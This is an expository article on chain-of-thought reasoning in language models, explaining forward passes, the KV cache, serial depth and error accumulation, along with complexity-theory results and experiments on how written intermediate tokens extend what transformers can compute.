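# Chain of thought as extra computation for language models, and the limit on what passes between steps

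## How a language model produces text, and what a chain of thought is

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer and then uses as input while it writes the rest. Given a word problem about a shopping bill, a model may write the subtotal, then the discount, and then the amount due. Since about 2022, this has become the usual way to get language models to solve problems that take several steps, and companies now train their models to write very long chains of thought. It helps because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, with the same fixed number of processing stages for each piece.

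A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate between English and German. The paper introduced the transformer, the type of neural network that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) still describes as the standard architecture for large language models. In the 2017 version, one half of the network processed the source sentence and the other half produced the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the second half.

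### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The model first looks up each token it has been given in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2017 model each vector had 512 numbers. Nothing else in the design marks word order, so Vaswani and colleagues also added a vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

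The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which tries to reverse-engineer very small transformers, calls this vector the residual stream as it is updated from layer to layer. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and each contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The value of the stream at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

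A layer has two parts. The second, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. The first is attention, and it is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) puts it. From the hidden state at each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. Roughly, the query encodes what the position is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value what it will hand over. The model compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and uses the results as weights:

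weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d)

output(t) = sum over s of weight(t, s) × v_s

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A layer does this several times in parallel. Each parallel computation is called a head and has its own learned projections. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer.

Information in this structure never moves backwards in the text, because Vaswani and colleagues masked out all later positions. It never moves down the stack either, because each layer's keys and values come from the hidden states at that layer. The equations in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), a paper on handling long inputs faster, make this explicit. So layer 10 at the current position can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 10, but what they computed at layer 50 is available only to layers at least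 that high.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the forward pass ends before any token is chosen.

Choosing the next token is a separate and much simpler step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. Lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrate the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling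 with a remark about the city's architecture. The second continuation is surely exaggerated, but a vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens that don't fit, and unrestricted sampling will pick one if it draws often enough. Another setting, the temperature T, divides every score before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly.

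### From one token to the next

A language model must run another forward pass for each additional token. In a tutorial with working code, Sebastian Raschka follows a model that starts from the word "Time". The first forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks "flies". That word becomes the input at the second position. The model looks up the embedding for "flies", sends it through all the layers, and gets a new set of probabilities. The program picks "fast", which becomes the next input.

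The model looks up the embedding of "flies" in the same table as before. The vector is the same whether the model gave the word a probability of 90% or 20%, whether "passes" was a close second, and whether the model wrote the word or a user typed it. Only the chosen token goes back to the first layer, not the final hidden state that produced those probabilities.

The second pass can still use work from the first. At every layer, attention at "flies" can use the keys and values of "Time". These never change, because "Time" cannot attend to later tokens, so programs store them in a KV cache (short for keys and values) instead of recomputing them at each step. Each step adds the entries for one new token. The model can process all the tokens of a long prompt in parallel, because they are already known, and add their entries to the cache together. After that, it has to proceed token by token.

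Raschka ran a small model of 124 million parameters with and without the cache. With the cache, it produced 200 tokens about five times faster, and the text was the same. So the cache saves work without adding information. If someone deleted it halfway through a sentence, the model could rebuild it from the tokens written so far. This makes it hard to say how much passes from one step to the next, since a single token is very little data and the cache can be very large.

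Earlier networks did something close to passing the top hidden state on to the next step. In a recurrent neural network, a leading design for language before 2017, the hidden state at each word depends on the hidden state at the word before. Vaswani and colleagues deliberately gave this up, because a network in which each step depends on the previous one must process a training text one word at a time, however many processors are available. A self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number that grows with the length of the text. Their smaller model finished training in twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

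The method that exploits this is teacher forcing. The model trains on text that already exists, so the correct token at every position is known beforehand, and each position receives the true preceding tokens as its input, whatever the model would have written there itself. The quantity that training reduces, as lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* set it out, is

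L = − sum over t of log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where y_t is the true token at position t. In words, the model pays a penalty at each position according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next. All the terms can be computed side by side. If the first layer at one position needed the top hidden state from the position before, the terms would have to wait for each other again, and this is a large part of why the proposals to pass on more than a token have been hard to adopt.

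### Writing out the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. In the paper's illustration, a model that answers at once gives 27, while a model that writes out the steps puts down 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. To answer directly, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition with nothing written in between. When it writes out the steps, the "3" is a token that enters the next forward pass at the first layer, like any word in the prompt, so all the layers are available for the addition.

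Wei and colleagues defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They trace the idea of having models write such steps to earlier work by Ling and colleagues (2017) and Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Language models in 2021 could write simple programs but failed to add long numbers. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble was having to do the task in one forward pass, where the fixed number of layers prevents a model from doing more computation for a harder sum.

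To fix this, they kept the network the same and changed the task, training models to write the intermediate work into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text first adds the ones column, where 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1. It then adds 2 + 5 + 1 to get 8, so the answer is 86. The text records the carry separately so that the model can use it in the next step.

Nye and colleagues also saw an advantage in passing only tokens between steps. A network that feeds its own vectors back to itself over many steps can build up small errors until the result is useless. A model that must choose a definite token at each step rounds off its state, so a slightly inaccurate representation of a 6 becomes a 6. They hoped the scratchpad would have this effect, whereas most later discussion treats the limit to tokens purely as a loss.

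A sufficiently large model doesn't need the special training. In one of their tests, Nye and colleagues placed four worked examples before each new problem, a technique called few-shot prompting. The task was to evaluate polynomials, and a model of 137 billion parameters got 20.1% right with a scratchpad, compared with 8.8% when it answered directly. Wei and colleagues relied entirely on few-shot prompting and applied it to word problems and commonsense questions, with the steps in ordinary language. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight example problems with worked solutions by hand, and the model continued in the same style. The method improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

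The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats scratchpads and chains of thought as different because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, while the values in a chain of thought merely appear one after another. That seems to be a difference in how people lay out the text. For the network, both are earlier tokens that it can attend to, so one term can cover both.

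*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were optional too. The method starts the answer with "Let's think step by step" and lets the model continue. A second prompt then contains the question, the model's reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Hand-written examples still did better, at 48.7%.

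Up to this point, models imitated worked solutions that people had written, either in the training text or in the prompt. The next change was to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning text from users.

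The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave a fuller public account in *DeepSeek-R1*. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company took a model that had so far only learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning between two markers, and training favoured attempts that scored above the average for that problem. The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning, but the reasoning still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

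R1-Zero's chains of thought were not always pleasant to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in one language, and reported that the reward made the model slightly worse at the tasks.

The leading models of late 2026 still reason in this way. Raschka, writing in September 2026 about OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra, describes it as a reasoning model like its predecessors, trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and producing intermediate text before the answer. He illustrates what such models do with the problem of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. A model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and goes back to try 3 and 7. Each attempt is ordinary text, produced one token at a time by the loop above. Some researchers want to replace that text with vectors that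 the model passes to itself, informally called "neuralese". *What is neuralese?*, a critical commentary published shortly before Astra's release, reported that no publicly available model was known to do so.

This raises two questions. The first is how much computation a model gains by writing tokens before it answers, and for which problems the gain matters. The second is how much the model loses because only the chosen token can return to the first layer, without most of what the model computed to choose it.

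## How written steps add computation

A model runs one more forward pass for each token it writes before its answer. The extra pass adds arithmetic. It can also increase serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Finally, it adds a position that later passes can read, which gives the model more working memory. Extra tokens don't always add all three. A thousand meaningless dots in the prompt add as much arithmetic and as many positions as a thousand tokens of reasoning, but they add no serial depth.

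### Arithmetic and memory

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying vectors by the model's parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, sets out, so a token costs about two operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then only these active parameters count. Attention costs extra, and the cost grows with the length of the text, because each new token has to compare itself with all the earlier ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the total for a token with n tokens of context as

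operations = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × n

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. At two operations per active parameter, the first term is 98 billion operations per token, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens takes about 98 trillion. A model would need about 49 trillion active parameters to do that many operations on one token in a single pass.

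If the model used ordinary attention, with the heads in each layer together as wide as its hidden state of 7,168 numbers, the second term would be about 1.75 million operations for every token of context. After 1,000 tokens, that would be less than 2% of the first term, and the two would become equal only at about 56,000 tokens. *InftyThink* (2025), which proposes splitting long chains into segments, likewise found that attention accounts for most of the computation in small models, but in larger ones only when the chain is extremely long. At a million tokens, ordinary attention would take 18 times as much computation as everything else in this example. DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoids that by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, reading only the most relevant merged entries.

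The cache also holds the extra memory. With ordinary attention, each token adds 2 × layers × hidden size numbers to it, or about 875,000 here, according to a formula in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). Compression makes the real figure far smaller. All of these numbers can be rebuilt from the text, so the memory is useful because it gives the model room to keep results. In a long multiplication, for example, a model can write down four partial products and read all of them when it adds them up.

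### Depth

If a model with 60 layers answers immediately, the longest chain of dependent operations goes up through the 60 layers and ends at the answer. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen the chain, because attention never carries information to a lower layer. The chain can move to a later position only while it also moves up.

A written token gets around the limit because the model feeds it back in at the first layer, so it can go through all 60 layers again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. If each of 1,000 tokens depends on the one before, the chain can run through about 60,000 layers. The hidden states in the cache don't return to the first layer, and Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call them "depth-frozen".

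Now suppose someone fixes the 1,000 tokens in advance and puts them in the prompt. The model processes them in parallel, like the rest of the prompt, so the longest chain is still 60 layers. For a model with 60 layers and 49 billion active parameters, ignoring the question and the computation used for attention, the three cases compare as follows.

| | Arithmetic | Longest dependent chain | Added positions |
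|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 98 billion operations | 60 layers | 0 |
| Answer after 1,000 tokens fixed in advance | about 98 trillion | 60 layers | 1,000 |
| Answer after 1,000 generated tokens | about 98 trillion | up to about 60,000 layers | 1,000 |

The 60,000 is an upper limit. A model reciting a memorised poem also writes its tokens one after another, but it hardly needs the depth. Experiments with filler tokens can test whether the arithmetic and positions in the middle row are useful by themselves.

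Layers are a rough unit, because one layer contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the longest path through a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so even a sum over thousands of numbers is not very deep. They put the depth of one pass through Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, at no more than 4,490. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow more powerful basic operations and get 1,954 for the same model. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

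depth of one pass ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the hidden size and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, this comes to 4,740 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 5,340 for a million. So a thousand times more text to read adds about 13% to the depth, while writing 1,000 tokens can multiply it by a thousand.

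Developers have added serial computation mostly through longer chains of thought, and have not deepened the single pass much. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and they estimate that on current trends it would double every three to four years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

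### Following a table, composing permutations

A prompt might contain a table of 1,000 numbered rows, each giving the number of another row. The task is to start at row 17 and move to the row whose number is given, 500 times in a row. Row 17 gives 402, row 402 gives 88, and row 88 gives 731.

A model that writes out its steps starts by writing "402". In the next pass, attention at that token finds row 402 in the prompt and copies its entry, 88. This takes at most a few of the 60 layers. The written token holds only the current place in the table. The table stays in the prompt, and the earlier entries matter only for counting the 500 steps, so it's safer to write the number of each step as well.

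Without writing intermediate steps, a model needs at least one layer for each lookup, so 60 layers cannot make 500 lookups one by one. In principle, it could work out where two steps lead from every row, use that to work out four steps, then eight, and reach 512 in nine rounds. This method needs much more arithmetic but much less depth. It suits a language model badly, though, because a row cannot attend to the rows below it.

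Composing permutations is a similar task in which the shortcut fits better. Each item in a long list is a way of rearranging five objects, and the task is to find their combined effect. A model that writes out its steps keeps a running result of five numbers, and at each step it reads that result and the next item. A model could instead combine neighbouring items in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes nine rounds for a list of 500. A model with 60 layers seems to have enough depth for that, if it can learn the method.

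Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on this task from scratch. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, the models solved the task, even though a chain counted as correct only if every token was right. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained another version to output the running results at the positions of the input items, without feeding them back. This version had the same information during training but still failed on this task. It did well up to moderate lengths on addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel.

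Another task was repeated squaring modulo a prime. Starting from 3, modulo 101, the sequence goes 9, 81, 97, 16. One token can hold the current number, and a model that writes out each step needs only a single layer. Some cryptography relies on a related problem with large moduli having no shortcut. But the primes in the test were all below 1,000, so the results are better evidence of what such models learn than of what they cannot do.

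Large language models show a similar gap. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words and asked them to add up the numbers for a list of these words. The paper reports the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not handle more than six words. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

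The order of the words doesn't matter, so a model could look up all the numbers at once and add them in pairs, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. The models probably have enough layers to do this, but they have not learned to use them that way, so the result doesn't directly measure depth. Writing helps because it lets them work in small steps they can already do, instead of the parallel method they lack.

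### When one entry is wrong

If the model writes 403 instead of 402, the next pass looks up row 403. The answer will then be wrong even if every later lookup is correct, unless the wrong path and the right path reach the same row. With permutations the two paths never meet, so only a second mistake could cancel the first. In a running sum, an error of 1 carries through unchanged to the end.

Suppose each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself. The chance of getting through t steps is then p^t. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to get the number of steps at which the chance of success has dropped to s:

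H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing a chain without an error falls to one half after 69 steps and is below 1% for 500 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it falls to one half after 693 steps and is 61% for 500 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the feasible chain about ten times longer.

Real models depart from this in both directions. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models the words one at a time and asked for the running total after each, with no written reasoning. Most models got the first total right almost every time, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the conversation contained, the more the model made, and using larger models did not fix this. Qwen3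 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when all the previous answers were wrong. But these errors were in earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to those answers when they reasoned, so the result doesn't show that a chain of thought can still reach the right answer after a mistake of its own.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula overstates how quickly errors accumulate, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given what precedes them, errors matter mainly at a small number of key tokens, and models often revise earlier statements. This seems right for prose. In the table task, though, every entry is a key token, so p^t is a fair description unless the model checks its work. It can still read the table and all the earlier entries to do this, but going back takes more tokens, and the model first has to detect that something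 is wrong.

### Why training cannot run the same loop cheaply

If a training text contains the worked solution, the model doesn't have to follow the chain, because the entries 402, 88 and 731 are already in the text. In one parallel pass, it learns to predict 88 after 402, 731 after 88, and all the other steps, so it practises 500 separate lookups.

When nobody has written the solution, the model has to generate it, and the depth of the computation is the number of tokens times the depth of one pass, as Besta and colleagues set out. Adding processors cannot reduce this depth for a single chain. Once the chain exists, the model can train on all its tokens in parallel because they are already known. Generation takes less arithmetic than training, with two operations per active parameter for each token compared with about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many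 operations as the forward pass. But generating tokens one after another causes delays, which developers reduce by generating many chains at once and scoring the finished ones while longer ones are still running.

Writing out reasoning before each prediction is practical for a limited set of problems, but not for all the text a model learns from. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. If it had written 1,000 tokens of reasoning before predicting each one, it would have generated 33 quadrillion tokens. In ordinary pretraining, a model therefore gets one forward pass per prediction.

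Generated chains are also harder to learn from. Within a forward pass, training can trace an error back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this tracing stops at the sampled token, because a choice between separate symbols has no slope. If the final answer is wrong, training can't trace the error back through the chain to the mistake, 403. Reinforcement learning works around this by scoring whole attempts. It also has an advantage over training on worked solutions, which always show the model a correct previous entry. A model that trains on its own chains sees its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them.

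## What has been proved about the number of steps

A model that answers without writing intermediate steps uses the same number of layers for a list of ten items as for a list of ten thousand. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can be used to prove which problems the model cannot solve with a fixed number of layers, and how many written tokens are enough to overcome this limit. The proofs compare transformers with circuits.

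### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute with bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for every length n. The classes below differ mainly in how the depth may grow with n. In all of them, the size (or the running time, for P) may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

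| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | fixed depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | checking whether a text contains a given symbol |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | adding up n numbers |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | composing n permutations of five objects |
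| P | any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because TC0 circuits have majority gates, which let them count, while AC0 circuits cannot tell whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and P, but nobody had proved this by August 2026, when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveyed the field.

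The examples for NC1 and P are among the hardest problems in their classes. Barrington proved in 1986 that AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into composing permutations of five objects, so if TC0 circuits could compose these permutations, they could solve everything in NC1. Likewise, if TC0 circuits could solve the circuit evaluation problem, they could solve everything in P.

A transformer that answers at once is in TC0 because one can rebuild it as a circuit, layer by layer. The usual proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then joins these circuits. Attention is the hard part because it averages over as many as n values, but majority gates can add n numbers in fixed depth. A transformer with 60 layers gives a deeper circuit than one with a single layer, but the depth still doesn't depend on n. Filler tokens in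 the prompt don't change this, because they make the circuit larger but not deeper.

The result depends on how many bits the model calculates with. Theorists usually assume about log n bits, which is enough to number the positions and to spread attention evenly over them. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of bits is limited to AC0. Real models don't fit either assumption well. Li and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format of Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot average evenly over 257 tokens, although it accepts 4,096. They also accounted for the rounding that real hardware does after every addition. With that rounding and log n bits, their proof of the TC0 limit covers fixed-point numbers but not the floating-point numbers that models use.

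These results describe what happens as n grows without end, and the limits may not matter at practical lengths. Combining 500 permutations in pairs takes nine rounds. If each round took one layer, 60 layers would be enough for 2⁶⁰ permutations, about a billion billion. So the TC0 limit cannot explain why a 60-layer model fails on a list of 500. It shows only that no fixed number of layers works for every length, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. The limit matters at much smaller sizes for circuit evaluation, where nobody knows a general shortcut of this kind and a circuit 500 gates deep might take hundreds of layers.

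### From a few tokens to polynomially many

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let a model write t tokens before it answers, where t may grow with the input length n. For the class CoT(t) of problems that such a model can solve, they proved

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

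TIME and SPACE refer to a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. A transformer that writes t tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can compute in about t steps. A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer, using little more memory than the written tokens take up, because it can recompute everything else from them. The imitation takes time proportional to the square of the text length because every token attends to all earlier ones.

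A logarithmic chain has only about 20 tokens for an input of a million. By the memory bound, a model with such a chain can solve only problems that need logarithmic memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which so short a chain would help. Li and colleagues showed that if the model uses fixed-point numbers, it stays within TC0. If each of the 20 tokens is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This multiplies the circuit's size by about n and adds only a fixed amount of depth. A chain of n tokens would have 2ⁿ possibilities, too many for a circuit to try this way.

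A linear chain, with about as many tokens as the input, is enough to recognise any regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton has a fixed number of states, reads its input once, and updates its state after every symbol. For example, an automaton that composes permutations of five objects needs 120 states, one for each arrangement. The transformer writes the state after each symbol as a token. In the next pass, that token is the input, attention fetches the next symbol from the prompt, and the feed-forward network looks up the new state. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 tokens. Context-free languages describe nested structures, such as brackets in program code. The time bound implies that linear chains cannot recognise all of these languages unless there is an algorithm that does so in roughly n² time. The best algorithms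 known when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote were slower.

A transformer that generates n² chain-of-thought tokens for an input of n tokens can decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. However, n² tokens would be 100 million for a 10,000-token input, and Merrill and Sabharwal expected that running a large model for polynomially many passes would usually be impractical.

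The hard part of the proof is memory, because a Turing machine overwrites its tape but a language model cannot change what it has already written. In the construction, each token therefore records only what changed in one step: the new state, the symbols written and the direction of movement. To read the tape at the current position, the model adds up all the moves so far, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same position, and retrieves the symbol written there.

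Attention computes averages, though, and not sums. At the 10th token, place 3 on the tape appears as 3/10, and at the 20th as 3/20, so the two don't match. But the model can also compute 1/10 and 1/20, and the pair (3/10, 1/10) points in the same direction as (3/20, 1/20). Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length, removes the difference. Merrill and Sabharwal define

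φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

so that φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1) for every i. The dot product of φ(q, 1) and φ(k, 1) is 1 only if q = k, which lets attention find the matching place.

The proofs of the limits on what a chain can do assume only that the model calculates with about log(n + t) bits. The constructions assume three more things. Attention is "saturated", meaning each head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score, while softmax gives every position some weight. A token cannot attend to itself, though the result on regular languages doesn't need this assumption. The model can also normalise a selected part of the hidden state, while standard transformers normalise all of it. Softmax attention is probably not a serious obstacle. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax and logarithmic precision can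 also simulate any Turing machine if their chains may be as long as necessary.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues proved a similar result using circuits. T written tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even a very deep one. Each token is the output of one gate.

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, applies NOT to the first, and then applies AND to the result and the second input. The model can evaluate this circuit by computing one gate per pass. If the inputs are 0 and 1, they are the first two tokens. The position encoding at the second token specifies the first gate, a NOT that reads position 1. Attention fetches the 0, the feed-forward network flips it, and the model writes 1 as the third token. The position encoding at the third token specifies an AND that reads positions 2 and 3. Both hold a 1, so the model writes 1, which is the circuit's output.

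This construction works with a fixed number of bits per number, and the hidden state only has to grow in proportion to log n to hold the addresses of the gates. But the position encodings contain the whole circuit, so a longer input, which needs a different circuit, also needs different encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths, which is closer to what people mean by a model that has learned an algorithm.

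Computing one gate per token also uses little of what a forward pass can do. Li and colleagues showed that if the hidden state may grow polynomially with n, and the model calculates with log n bits, it can evaluate a whole TC0 circuit for each token. The problems solvable with T tokens are then exactly those solvable by circuits with about T gates, where a gate may be an AND, OR or NOT or a whole TC0 circuit. Such a chain of thought is a sequence of large parallel computations, each passing one symbol to the later ones.

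In their experiments, Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and kept the hidden size at 512. They trained each model from scratch for up to a million steps on fresh examples. Besides the permutation and squaring tasks described earlier, they used circuit evaluation. The prompt lists the gates in order with four tokens for each: the type of gate, the numbers of its two input gates, and its own number. The chain of thought repeats this list with each gate number replaced by that gate's value.

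On all three tasks, models that wrote the steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. Models that answered directly needed far more layers or failed at every depth tried. The gap was widest for the shallowest models, as expected if written steps make up for missing depth. The training data contained a correct chain for every problem, so the models did not have to discover the method.

### How short a chain can be

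A Turing machine can imitate a chain of t tokens in about t² + n² steps, so a problem that takes n⁶ steps needs a chain of at least about n³ tokens. Such problems exist by the time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, which proves that a Turing machine with more time can solve more problems. So for any fixed power of n, some problems in P need a chain longer than that power, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The memory bound gives another minimum, because a problem that needs an amount s of memory beyond log n needs at least about s tokens.

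If a model calculates with a fixed number of bits, even telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd takes a proved minimum number of steps. With a chain of log n tokens for an input of n bits, such a model can solve only problems in the class AC0, which excludes this one, so it must fail on long enough inputs. With n tokens, it can write down after each bit whether the count so far is odd. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), whom Kolaitis and Sengupta cite, worked out minimum chain lengths for a range of algorithmic problems, for transformers that attend only to the highest-scoring positions.

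Simulating a Turing machine makes chains much longer than most algorithms need, because the machine has to move along its tape cell by cell, whereas attention can go straight to any earlier token. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate a Word RAM instead. Textbook algorithms assume a machine of this kind, which reads or writes any memory cell in one step and does arithmetic on whole numbers of about log(n + t) bits.

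In one construction, the chain of thought is a log of memory changes. For each instruction, the model writes the address of a memory cell and its new value, bit by bit. To read a cell, attention retrieves the latest entry with that address. An algorithm of t steps takes about t × log(n + t) tokens. If it multiplies or divides, it takes about t × log²(n + t), because the model has to write out the intermediate work. Simulating the algorithm through a Turing machine instead can take about t² tokens.

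Sorting a list of n items, for example, takes about n log n operations, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 items. A Turing machine may need n² log n steps, or about 10 million. With the new method, each operation takes about 14 tokens, so the chain has about 140,000 tokens. These figures leave out constant factors, which could be large, but the saving grows with the length of the list.

Chains that write out every result cannot be much shorter. Writing a w-bit number in symbols from a fixed vocabulary takes a number of tokens proportional to w, so t results take at least about t × log(n + t) tokens. The method reaches this minimum for algorithms that don't use multiplication or division. With a realistic vocabulary, the log factor may matter less, because a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could represent any 17-bit number as a single token. The sorting example needs only 14 bits.

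The construction assumes that each head attends to only one position, the latest of those tied for the highest score, and that the hidden state grows in proportion to log² n. Li, Svete and colleagues avoid the growing hidden state by adding a recurrent layer, which carries a small state from each position to the next. They also prove a similar result for models that pass on vectors instead of words. The three designs they cover do not include a transformer with a fixed-size hidden state and ordinary written tokens.

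### What some weights can do and what training finds

All these constructions set the weights by hand. They prove that some transformer can carry out a certain computation, but training may never find those weights. The limits also apply to trained models, because if no setting of the weights can solve a problem with a chain of a given length, training cannot find one. Merrill and Sabharwal make this distinction and leave the question of learning to later work.

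The experiments of Li and colleagues partly close the gap by showing that training can find suitable weights for three serial tasks when every example includes the correct steps. Under teacher forcing, the model practises each step separately, and each step is easy. Learning from the final answer alone is much harder, because the model first has to come up with a useful chain, and the theorems give no reason to expect that it will.

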